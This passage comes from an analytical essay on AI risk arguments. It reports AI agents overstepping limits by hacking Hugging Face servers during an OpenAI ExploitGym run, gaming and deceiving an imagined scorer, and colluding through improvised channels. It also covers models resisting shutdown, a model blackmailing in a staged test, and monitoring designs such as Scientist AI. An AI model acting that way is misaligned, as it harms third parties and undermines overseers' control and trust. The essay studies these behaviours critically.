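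Thorstad doesn't find the models' resistance to shutdown surprising, because they had a task to finish and no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. When Palisade then told them to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to zero in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 percent when Palisade added that it should comply even if shutdown interfered with the task. It still resisted 2 percent of the time when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

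A Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same test to find out why it resisted shutdown. They report in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that the model was making a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they made it explicit that shutdown came first, the resistance stopped. According to Thorstad, they also told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, which was to ask for the next problem as usual, and none resisted. The models also complied when they learned that they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system.

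A model attached to its own existence would have had the strongest reason to resist in that last version, so the model's compliance is good evidence that it had originally resisted because it was trying to finish its task, even past a limit. Researchers on both sides of the dispute have since agreed that something like a drive to finish tasks explains much of the resistance. This is still a small example of the chess robot's logic, but the goal came from the prompt, and a better prompt could override it. The quiz gives no evidence that a model carries a wish to survive from one task to the next, though it wasn't designed to rule that out.

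Thorstad also objects to drawing wide conclusions from the quiz because it was a single task, nobody would have been harmed if a model had carried on with its maths, and Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance to shutdown. The objection about Grok 4 is fair for the reworded prompts but not for the original one, under which models from two companies resisted nearly every time. A company that deploys a drug agent might well write the original kind of prompt, because it is thinking about drugs and not about which instruction should take priority if somebody needs to switch the agent off.

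A more recent staged test is harder to explain as models trying to complete a task. Researchers at the University of California found that models sometimes acted to keep other models from being shut down, and did so more often when they knew of other models in the scenario. The researchers suggested to Fortune (2026) that the models may be copying patterns in human writing, where people protect their loved ones and even strangers, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Either would be closer to misplaced concern than to indifference, but could still make it harder for people to shut a model down.

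### The chimpanzee objection

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares this kind of research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The psychologist Herbert Terrace thought his chimpanzee Nim was forming sentences until he studied the videotapes and saw that Nim was often repeating what his teachers had just signed. Summerfield and colleagues think that studies of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't want, risk the same mistakes. They criticize these studies for relying on striking anecdotes, using too few control conditions, describing models in words that assume human motives, and lacking a clear theory of what would count as scheming.

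The blackmail test is open to this criticism. The description "Claude blackmailed its supervisor to save itself" includes a motive as well as an action, and Anthropic had set up the office scenario much as Nim's teachers had set up his lessons.

The field has started doing what the critics asked. Google DeepMind changed a few sentences in Palisade's prompt, compared the results and ruled out an exciting explanation in favour of a mundane one. This works only if the test is easy to repeat, as the maths quiz was. Another reply to the critics is that a single model that resists shutdown refutes the claim that models never do, even if it reveals nothing about how often or why. This reply is weaker because premises 2 and 3 are about why models behave as they do.

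Claude behaved better in runs it thought were tests, which suggests that staged scenarios can also make models look better than they are. So it matters how agents behave outside staged scenarios.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks requires an agent to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a short piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI switched off the usual safeguards against hacking and launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without open internet access.

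The agents found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face locked them out on the 13th. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on the 19th and connected it to the break-in the next day.

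Warning signs had appeared earlier. In May, an agent in training couldn't reach a file it needed, so it left a note for others: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" On 27 June, a monitoring alert led OpenAI's staff to agents using an internal service as a message board, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

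OpenAI let outsiders study the reasoning the agents had written down while working. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at the company with about 1,300 transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

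The attack was unnecessary. According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents had a method within four hours that would produce the flag for any task, and they could have submitted their flags and received full marks. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag they had got in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool the scorer they imagined, and they broke into Hugging Face largely to look for clues about it.

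METR had an AI model tag the motives that 100 agents expressed when they joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruits. An agent could have several:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
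| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive for about 60 of them was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or transcripts. OpenAI's report focuses more on the solutions and describes agents that looked for answers online. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, compared the agents to students who steal an answer key. But she told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that they kept working together after they had the answers, and turned to the system that would score them and might catch them.

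### Did they know they were doing wrong?

In late July, before these reports came out, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have seen their work as cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

The transcripts contradict the first idea. METR found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its assignment, and agents often wrote that it was not. One acknowledged this and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." So the explanation that works for the maths quiz, that the models misread which instruction came first, doesn't work here. Some agents may have read the rule about using only the specified flaw as a rule about scoring, not as a limit on what they could do to other people's computers. But one agent wrote that the user had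 authorised only the target server.

Carreira's impression that the agents were cautious has more support. One agent had obtained a key that could reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to use the key that way because of "huge ethical risks" (METR's paraphrase), though it continued to use stolen credentials. Another agent proposed on the message board that it email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. A third agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. At least one agent refused to take part in the attack.

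These were exceptions. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for some hours, and over 90 percent of them soon joined the attack. METR found that ethical doubts rarely limited what agents did. Only three to six agents in all the transcripts considered alerting a human, and none tried.

This last finding may be the most important for premise 2. The agents put great effort into deceiving the automated scorer, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contain small pieces of faked output from experiments with how to do it. They showed very little interest in deceiving people. That is reassuring if the worry is a secret plot against humanity, but it also suggests that the agents hardly considered people at all. They thought about the scorer because they had to satisfy it to pass, and they rarely asked what the test was for or who would have to repair the servers. Apart from the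 few that considered somebody outside, the agents were quite close to indifferent in the argument's sense.

### Power for the sake of a test score

None of the ExploitGym tasks required control of another company's servers. The agents' goal was only to pass a test, but they sought that control because it might be useful, as premise 3 predicts. METR found that many had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something. The agents also took over a third party's computing sandbox to get better internet access, and by 13 July they had administrator credentials for the OpenAI service that carried their messages.

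However, the agents seem to have sought power only as far as it helped with the test. The agent that organised much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's network would connect to its own task. It seemed to lose interest when its helpers found no connection, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so its run may have been over. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, one agent considered creating new ones and then waited. Another told its peers that the route was no longer worth trying.

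The agents showed little sign of seeking survival, the first item on Bostrom's list of useful means. Several of their experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them, so coordinators recruited volunteers, preferably ones that had nearly used up their computing budget. One agent that still had a large budget hesitated before agreeing to end its run for the group, then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It thought it had already spoiled its chances by seeing a flag it shouldn't have seen.

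This doesn't refute instrumental convergence, since any one copy of a model is expendable if many others pursue roughly the same goal. But the familiar picture of a single machine resisting shutdown may be a poor guide to what large groups of agents will do. Switching off an agent accomplishes much less if it has already posted its notes to a thousand others.

### What training had rewarded

Training may partly explain this behaviour. OpenAI reviewed the training of the internal research model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, which the website didn't allow. It took control of the machine, changed the time from there and was also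 rewarded. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common during one training run.

Agents learned to work together in a similar way. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes the habit spread to improvised channels it never intended. Training then reinforced the use of those channels in the rare cases where agents found them.

This is how the drug agent would learn to hide evidence of liver damage. The training record is stronger evidence for premise 2 than the attack alone, because it shows how ordinary training can produce agents that override limits they understand. But the limits in these tasks were mostly rules about computers. The agents had little practice in weighing a score against somebody's health, so it's hard to infer how they would choose between the two.

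Impossible tasks made this behavior more common. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among the 198, out of 898, that no model has ever solved. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join in when they had more time to think. Agents with solvable problems mostly solved them, while agents with unsolvable problems and several days to work started examining the limits of their environment.

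### How much the transcripts can prove

There was far too much material for three people to read, so METR used AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the analysis. The same model had powered about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. METR noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that a disguised piece of code was malicious. The investigators couldn't query the main model. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact what they published. Their remit also excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is the question that matters most for assessing premise 5.

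Summerfield's warning about vocabulary also applies here. The agents wrote of altruism, honour and sacrifice, but models trained on human writing will use such words whether or not anything in them corresponds to what people mean. The evidence of what the agents did is stronger, because Hugging Face kept its own records of the intrusion and nobody disputes that the agents used credentials that belonged to other people.

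### How OpenAI rates the danger

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". But its technical report treats the incident as an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very long runs and messages from other agents. The company built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model has the same software and standing instructions as in ChatGPT. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on some of the agents' work from July and says the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

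A hundredfold reduction is large, but the number of remaining attacks depends on the starting rate and the number of agents. If 5 percent of agents would attack something without these protections, one in 2,000 would do it with them, or about 15 in a batch of 30,000. In July, a single agent posted working credentials where hundreds of others could use them. OpenAI's figure also describes conditions in its products, but this attack came from a research model it never intended to release, in a test that deliberately left out the protections. Developers' ratings of finished products don't cover what happens inside the company before then.

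Other evidence suggests that similar incidents happen on a smaller scale. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of smaller incidents across all the major AI companies, and said that Anthropic had reported agents escaping their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of its own, all of them in just 10 runs. If the actions had been spread at random, they would have occurred in about 18 runs, so an agent that had overstepped once seems to have been more likely to do so again. Most runs had no such action, just as most of OpenAI's agents never found the message board.

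Cotra, writing in a personal capacity for the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one. OpenAI's "outlier" and Cotra's "warning shot" could both be accurate, because a rare combination of circumstances can reveal a common disposition. The rise in probing during training suggests that this happened here.

### Telling indifference from error

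After the attack, METR urged companies to log such incidents and to have the most serious ones investigated to find the "motives" behind them and the training that produced those motives. Transcripts alone may not be enough to identify motives, since an agent's written reasons could be incomplete. Experiments that change one thing at a time would help more than transcripts.

Suppose researchers give the drug agent a task that is much easier with a login it isn't supposed to use. In some runs the rule against using it is vague, and in others it is unmistakable. The login belongs either to an idle test server or to a hospital system, where using it would interrupt the monitoring of patients. The task, the reward and the chance of getting caught stay the same. The percentages here are invented, but they show how often an agent of each kind might use the login:

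| | Vague rule, idle server | Clear rule, idle server | Clear rule, hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the rule | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Indifferent to people | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Cares a little about people | 40% | 40% | 5% |

Most of the models in the maths quiz fit the top row, because they stopped once the instruction was clear. The attack on Hugging Face resembles the middle column, because the agents understood the limit and damaged a company's servers but didn't threaten anyone's life. The attack is good evidence against a misunderstanding, but it doesn't show which of the bottom two rows the agents belong in. The vetoed email and the machines left running suggest that at least some of them belong in the last row. In the blackmail test, models harmed a person even after being told not to, which looks more like the middle row, but the test used a staged office that left them hardly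 any other way out.

The hospital version would work only if the agent believed the patients were real, which is difficult to achieve because models often suspect they are being tested. An indifferent agent might also leave the hospital alone because it had learned in training that graders check for harm to hospitals. Researchers could test for this by making the harm less obvious, so that the agent would discover it only by asking who used the system.

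Premise 3 needs a different experiment. An agent that takes a password it needs for its current task shows the narrow kind of power-seeking already seen in the quiz and the break-in. Researchers could give agents the chance to take valuable access that is irrelevant to the task, and see whether they take it and keep it for the next task. They could also train a goal into an agent instead of writing it in the prompt, then ask the agent to shut down without giving it any conflicting instruction. If it refused, the wording of the prompt could not explain the refusal, and rewording it would not fix the problem.

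## Whether capable tools can be kept from becoming agents

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were language models running in a loop with access to computers. One response is to leave out the loop and have AI advise people, who then decide what to do. If such advisers could do most of what agents do, people could have the benefits without worrying about premises 3 to 5. Researchers have argued since at least 2012 about whether this would work.

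### Karnofsky's planner

In 2012, the charity evaluator GiveWell considered recommending donations to Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then named the Singularity Institute. GiveWell's co-executive director, Holden Karnofsky (2012), argued against doing so in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, partly because he thought that giving an extremely powerful agent goals that suited humanity was the wrong problem to work on. He put the chance that this would end badly above 90 percent, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent people had checked the argument for the agent's safety.

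He preferred something like Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic, displays the best one and has no reason to trick him into taking it. He described the difference between a tool and an agent roughly like this:

```
Tool:   find the highest-scoring action; show it to the user, with reasons
Agent:  find the highest-scoring action; carry it out
```

A tool and an agent can use the same planner and differ only in the last step. Karnofsky thought nearly all existing software could run as a tool, and that people should expect the same of AGI by default.

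Some people told Karnofsky that a planner needs fresh data, and that gathering data is itself a way of acting. He answered that the tool could work with the data it had and tell people what else to collect. Others said that somebody would build the agent anyway, to get ahead of rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would probably ignore the institute's safety theories too, so the remedy would be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

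### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied that "make suggestions and do nothing else" is easy to say in English but very hard to turn into a safe program. One difficulty is that even Google Maps doesn't plan by checking every route, and harder problems require new methods. Computer scientists spent about 15 years proving that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 finding a program that could solve any position in 20. A planner able to beat people at problems like this would have to do original research and write its own code, whether or not it was allowed to act on the results.

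He also thought that showing the plan to the user was harder than it looked. Suppose the planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that it predicts will cure cancer. The chemist asks why, and nobody can check the answer. So the developers require explanations that people can understand. The planner now has to predict how the chemist will react to each possible explanation and choose one on that basis.

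Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader to show how a planner could go wrong. A patient asks it for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The planner tells him that he will certainly die soon, because it predicts that he will then kill himself, eliminating the disease at no cost.

Google Maps avoids this problem because it draws a route the same way regardless of what the driver will think of it. But the case for a cancer drug is much harder to follow than a map. Language models write a new explanation for each user, and the GPT-4o update showed how training on users' approval can teach a model to write what pleases them. GPT-4o was still a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because users decided what to do with its advice.

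Karnofsky thought a programmer could separate his program's two steps, scoring an action and carrying it out. This is harder with language models because nobody can point to the part of a neural network that does the scoring. But the second step is still separate, because a developer can delete the code that carries out what the model writes.

### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, doubted that AI needed to take the form of a single mind. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) starts from what AI systems already do, which is provide services by performing tasks. *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) summarises the idea as services that each deliver bounded results using bounded resources in a bounded time.

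In the drug project, one service would propose molecules, another would predict their toxicity, a third would design the trial and a fourth would draft the application. Each would stop after delivering its results, and the company's staff would choose among them.

Such a collection could be as general as any agent. In a set of workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) points out that research and development is a bundle of tasks that AI can automate. If the company needed a service that didn't exist, other services would develop it. AI could then keep improving AI without any agent trying to improve itself. Drexler's model includes agents, but he calls them just "a class of service-providing products" (quoted in an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Pablo, 2022).

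Services with bounded goals would have less reason to seek power, just as the agent that had to get only one drug approved had less reason to. But the company's owner may care more about profit than about molecules and applications. He would highly value an agent that he could tell to make as much money as possible and then leave alone. He could build one from Drexler's services by replacing his staff with a program that decides which service to call next.

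In 2023, Drexler acknowledged that language models had developed very differently from anything he had anticipated, though he thought his general picture still fitted. Companies now sell single models that each translate, write code and answer questions about chemistry. Each conversation is still a bounded task, but the bounds come from how people use the model, and people can also use the same model without those bounds.

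### Aguirre's three properties

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark, offers a test that applies to a single system or a collection. He thinks the worst dangers arise when AI combines high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (the breadth of tasks it can do) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A system with only two of these may still need a lot of managing, but he would forbid only systems that have all three at or above the level of top human experts.

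Applied to three familiar kinds of system, the test gives roughly these results:

| | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Low outside the game | Low | High, at chess |
| Passive question-answerer | Low | High | High |
| Coding agent | High | Fairly high | High |

The chess program may make a move that no grandmaster predicted, but it will only play chess. The question-answerer has two of the three properties, but it stays out of the dangerous category because people take the actions.

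Coding agents are the hard case. Aguirre lists advanced coding assistants as tools, which is fair for a program that suggests the next few lines to a programmer. But Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, mention AI runs that translated the 500,000 lines of Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, into another programming language in under two weeks. An agent that writes and runs code can also do much of what a computer can do, so its generality is hard to limit. It is close to having all three properties, even if its makers sell it as a programmer's assistant.

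Aguirre compares a tool to a chainsaw and a system with all three properties to a pet tiger. He doesn't claim that tools are safe, and his answer to whether people can manage very powerful ones is "a clear...maybe".

He also warns that pushing hard on one property tends to raise the others, and one of his examples, about reliability, shows how this can happen. A model that gets each step of a 20-step task right 97 percent of the time gets the whole task right only about half the time (0.97 to the 20th power is 0.54). At 99.9 percent per step, it would succeed 98 percent of the time, and it could take on nearly 700 steps before its chance of success fell to half. People tend to stop checking work when they rarely find anything wrong with it, so the model may end up working with less oversight even if its developers only wanted it to be more accurate.

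Aguirre suggests training models that can't plan far ahead, or question-answering models that avoid questions about what to do. Both restrictions would remove something customers want. For example, the second could keep a chemist from getting an answer about which compound to test next.

He would also let people combine tools into larger systems, much like Drexler's services, and accepts that such a system could be very general and very capable. It would pass his test only while people kept making its important decisions.

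### Why people hand over the decisions

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people wouldn't keep making tool AIs. His first reason is that agents are worth more to their users. Suppose a model takes one minute for each step of a project, and a chemist takes ten minutes to review it. A hundred steps take 100 minutes if the model works as an agent, but 1,100 minutes, more than two working days, if the chemist has to approve each one.

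Google's data centres went through this change. In 2016, an AI system recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and operators put them into effect. By 2018, the system was controlling the cooling directly under the operators' supervision, which allowed finer and more frequent adjustments with less work for them. The system was still narrow, so autonomy didn't bring it near Aguirre's danger zone, but the same pressure would bring a general-purpose model close to it.

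Gwern's second reason is that acting helps a system learn. Suppose the chemist wants to find the dose at which a compound becomes toxic to cells, and each test reliably shows whether one dose is toxic. A model that learns from tests at random doses needs about 2,000 of them, on average, to narrow the answer to a thousandth of the original range. If the model chooses the doses, it can halve the remaining range each time by testing the midpoint, so it needs ten tests.

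Karnofsky's answer about data works well here, because the model could recommend ten doses one after another while the chemist ran the tests. But it works badly for a system trained by reinforcement learning on millions of attempts, because nobody could carry out that many by hand.

Language models provide evidence on both sides. They got most of their wide knowledge by predicting existing text, so a system can become very general without acting. But developers may run out of good new text. Genewein and colleagues say that reinforcement learning on artificial tasks has started to play a major role in training, and that agents can often gather more experience by using more computing power. They also cite research suggesting that a model can't learn to decide well just from records of other people's decisions.

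People's use of AI in 2025 mostly fits Gwern's first argument. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, shows that the share of conversations in the Claude app in which users handed over a whole task rose from 27 to 39 percent between late 2024 and August 2025. Among businesses that had built Claude into their own software, 77 percent of use was automation. But by November, conversations in which people worked through something with Claude had regained a small lead in the app, at 52 percent. Many people evidently still want a tool when they use Claude themselves. And handing over a task can mean asking for a translated email, which involves far less autonomy than giving an AI a budget and an email account.

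Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, think a system could in theory answer questions at a superintelligent level without pursuing goals of its own. But they expect economic pressure to eliminate human oversight, because it is slow and expensive, and they think the most influential systems will probably be fully autonomous agents.

The pressure is real, but its strength depends on how much people insist on checking. If the chemist reviewed only the five steps that spend money or affect volunteers, the project would take 150 minutes instead of 1,100. She would still make the important decisions, and her company would lose little by keeping her. But it is hard to know in advance which steps are important. One warning sign before the attack on Hugging Face was a note in which an agent asked others for a missing file, and a busy reviewer might well have approved it.

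### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks a tool could be useful even in a world full of agents, because people could use it to check the agents' proposed actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, describes a design for such a tool, called Scientist AI. Its world model would generate theories to explain a set of observations, and its inference machine would use those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question.

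Suppose a volunteer in the drug trial develops liver damage. The world model produces two theories, that the drug harms the liver and that one batch was contaminated. Before the injury, the first theory had a probability of 10 percent and the second 90 percent. Such an injury was 60 percent likely under the first theory and 10 percent likely under the second. Multiplying each theory's probability by the likelihood of the injury gives 0.06 and 0.09. Dividing each by their sum gives the theories new probabilities of 40 and 60 percent.

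The company asks how likely the next volunteer is to suffer the same damage if the drug comes from a clean batch. The first theory implies a 30 percent chance, and the second implies 1 percent. The inference machine weighs both:

```
0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 1% = 12.6%
```

A system that relied only on the more likely theory would have reported 1 percent. Because Scientist AI considers several theories, it is less likely to be confidently wrong about something dangerous.

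An ordinary language model learns to write what people would write, and people often write to persuade, flatter or get their way. Scientist AI would instead treat a statement as something to explain. If a press release calls a drug safe, the explanation could be that the drug is safe or that the company wants to sell it.

Bengio and colleagues would train the system only to get probabilities right. For any given data and starting assumptions, each question has one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system could not bias its answers towards an outcome it preferred. A real system could only approximate this, because nobody can list and weigh every theory of how the world works, and it's hard to be sure the errors would be harmless.

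A company could use Scientist AI as a check on its agent by asking how likely each proposed action was to cause serious harm and blocking any action whose risk exceeded a limit. The limit would have to cover whole plans as well as single actions. If an agent took 1,000 actions that each had a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63 percent.

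Agents can also police each other to some extent. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of agents had to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One found a bug that let it rewrite a hard problem as a trivial one, and others copied the trick. But several agents denounced the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Genewein and colleagues add that such whistleblowers would need protection against collusion and persuasion. A monitoring system without goals would have no reason to collude, although the agents could still try to fool it, as those at OpenAI tried to fool the scorer they imagined.

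In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit to develop Scientist AI, with about $30 million in funding. He told the Guardian that LawZero would first show that the method worked, starting from openly available models. It would then try to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to fund a version as large as the leading models, because he said the system had to be at least as smart as the agent it was checking.

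Bengio and colleagues worked out an early piece of the mathematics in a 2024 paper, deriving upper limits on the chance that an action would cause harm and testing them in a simple simulated game. Judging the plans of an agent with a thousand collaborators is a much harder problem. *From AGI to ASI*, in a version updated several months after its June 2026 release, still discusses Scientist AI as a proposal. The design is therefore a good reason to think capability doesn't logically require agency, but weaker evidence that a non-agentic system could keep up with the best agents.

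### Answers that change the world

A system that only answers questions can still affect the world through its answers. Genewein and colleagues say that if such a system interacts with a persistent world, it is an agent that can act only by producing text. They worry that a system trained to predict accurately would have an incentive to make the world more predictable, or to manipulate users into asking easier questions.

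Suppose investors ask an AI system whether a new drug will succeed. If it predicts failure, they withdraw their money and the drug fails 95 percent of the time. If it predicts success, they keep funding the drug, which then succeeds 60 percent of the time. Even if the system had no goals of its own, training that rewards accurate forecasts would teach it to predict failure, because that prediction would be correct more often. The drug would then probably fail, although it would have had a 60 percent chance of success with continued funding.

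A forecasting system's training determines whether it has an incentive to influence the results it predicts. If developers score it only against trials that finished before they built it, its answers can't change the results, so it gets no reward for influencing them. The incentive arises when they also train it on forecasts that people have read and acted on.

Stuart Armstrong and a colleague proposed a way around this problem in 2017. A machine would choose a few of the system's answers at random and hide them from everyone, and the developers would score the system only on those. The system would then learn to predict what happens when nobody reads its forecast. The method works only for questions that somebody can later check, and the investors would still have to work out how reading the forecast changed the outcome. Still, it shows that developers can reduce the incentive without making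 the system less intelligent.

A system with no incentive to manipulate anyone could still give harmful advice. If a chemist carries out its every suggestion without thinking, the system has nearly as much influence as an agent, because she turns its answers directly into actions. So how passive a question-answering system is depends partly on its users. A person who reads the answers can at least refuse a strange one, and she doesn't automatically report back so that the system can try something else.

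### Adding a loop

The other objection is that anyone can turn a good question-answerer into an agent. This is true even of a perfect Scientist AI that has no goals. The drug company could write a short program around it:

```
repeat:
    for each possible action:
        ask: how likely is approval if we do this?
    carry out the action with the highest probability
```

The goal is now in the program. If hiding the liver damage makes approval more likely, the program hides it. The Scientist AI would give an honest answer about how many patients the plan would hurt, but the program never sends it that question. The result is an agent that is indifferent to people and may seek power, even though the predictor it is built from works exactly as intended.

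Running a narrow tool in a loop does much less to make it an agent. AlphaFold in a loop predicts the shape of one protein after another, and a chess program in a loop plays one game after another. Like AlphaGo, both lack the knowledge of the world needed to plan anything else. The objection therefore doesn't refute premise 6 for narrow tools used on their own, but it is a serious problem for the premise when applied to general-purpose tools, which already have most of the knowledge an agent would need.

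Keeping such tools away from careless people will probably get harder. Using assumptions they consider conservative, Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI job will fall by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 million today would cost about $1,000 in five years.

Developers still have some control if they keep a model on their own computers and sell only its answers. They can run the harm check themselves and cut off a customer whose questions arrive too quickly and regularly to come from a person. If they publish the model, anyone who downloads it can add the loop and leave out the check.

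## What narrow AI and general agents have each done in medicine and science

Even if AI tools can become capable without becoming agents, people might still choose agents if agents would cure more diseases. Tegmark, Yampolskiy and Aguirre all think people would give up little by using only tools. Aguirre writes that people can create any beneficial technologies that AGI might create "with AI tools and without AGI". Narrow tools and general agents now both have a record in medicine and science, so this claim can be compared with results.

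### AlphaFold and its data

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold uses the protein's amino acid sequence and similar sequences from other species to predict the position of each atom, and it estimates how accurate each part of the prediction is.

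In 2020, AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, entered a contest whose organisers already had the correct shapes from unpublished experiments. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. Google DeepMind has since published predictions for over 200 million proteins, and two of the system's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

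Aguirre estimates that AlphaFold took a tiny fraction of the computation used to train GPT-4. DeepMind reported training the 2020 version for about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's own chips, which at full speed could have done about 7.5 × 10²¹ operations. OpenAI hasn't published a figure for GPT-4, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10²⁵. By these figures, AlphaFold needed less than 0.04 percent as much computation, not counting experiments before the final training run.

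AlphaFold's data were far more expensive, because biologists had to work out the roughly 170,000 protein structures it learned from one at a time. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* points out that AlphaFold's strength comes from this specialised collection, which took decades to build. Few other problems in biology have a comparable dataset, so AlphaFold's success is weaker evidence than it first seems that narrow tools could solve them.

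### A second pair of eyes

In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned women either to this or to reading supported by Transpara, a program that marks suspicious areas in the images and scores each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, so the program never cleared a woman by itself.

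Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. They also had 44 percent less reading to do, and the number of false alarms did not rise significantly. An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes as just short of statistical significance.

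Finding more cancers doesn't always help, because some would never have made the woman ill. A better sign that screening has improved is a fall in the number of cancers that appear between one screening and the next. That number was 12 percent lower with AI support. The difference could be chance, but the result is good evidence that the new method was no worse. The trial hasn't shown that fewer women die.

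The program is also worse at flagging cancers that appear between screenings. When researchers in Norway compared two versions, the newer one gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent. But both versions gave the top score to only about 45 percent of the cancers that appeared between screenings. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would read the mammograms that didn't get the top score.

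### A drug from a candidate model

Rentosertib is a real example of what the chemist's drug-candidate model is supposed to do. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to search for proteins that might drive the scarring and chose one called TNIK. It then used other models to generate molecules that would block TNIK. In *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the developers say they went from the target to a candidate ready for preclinical testing in about 18 months. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives the usual time as three to five years. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* warns that the company's figures are self-reported.

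*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the phase 2a trial, in which 71 patients in China received one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could force out after a deep breath rose by 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. A few patients had liver problems, diarrhoea or low potassium.

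The trial split 71 patients into four groups of only about 18 each and lasted 12 weeks, which is short for a disease that progresses over years. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* still includes the condition "if its efficacy is confirmed". People did most of the work after the computer proposed a molecule. They made the molecule, tested it in animals and in 78 healthy volunteers, and ran the trials.

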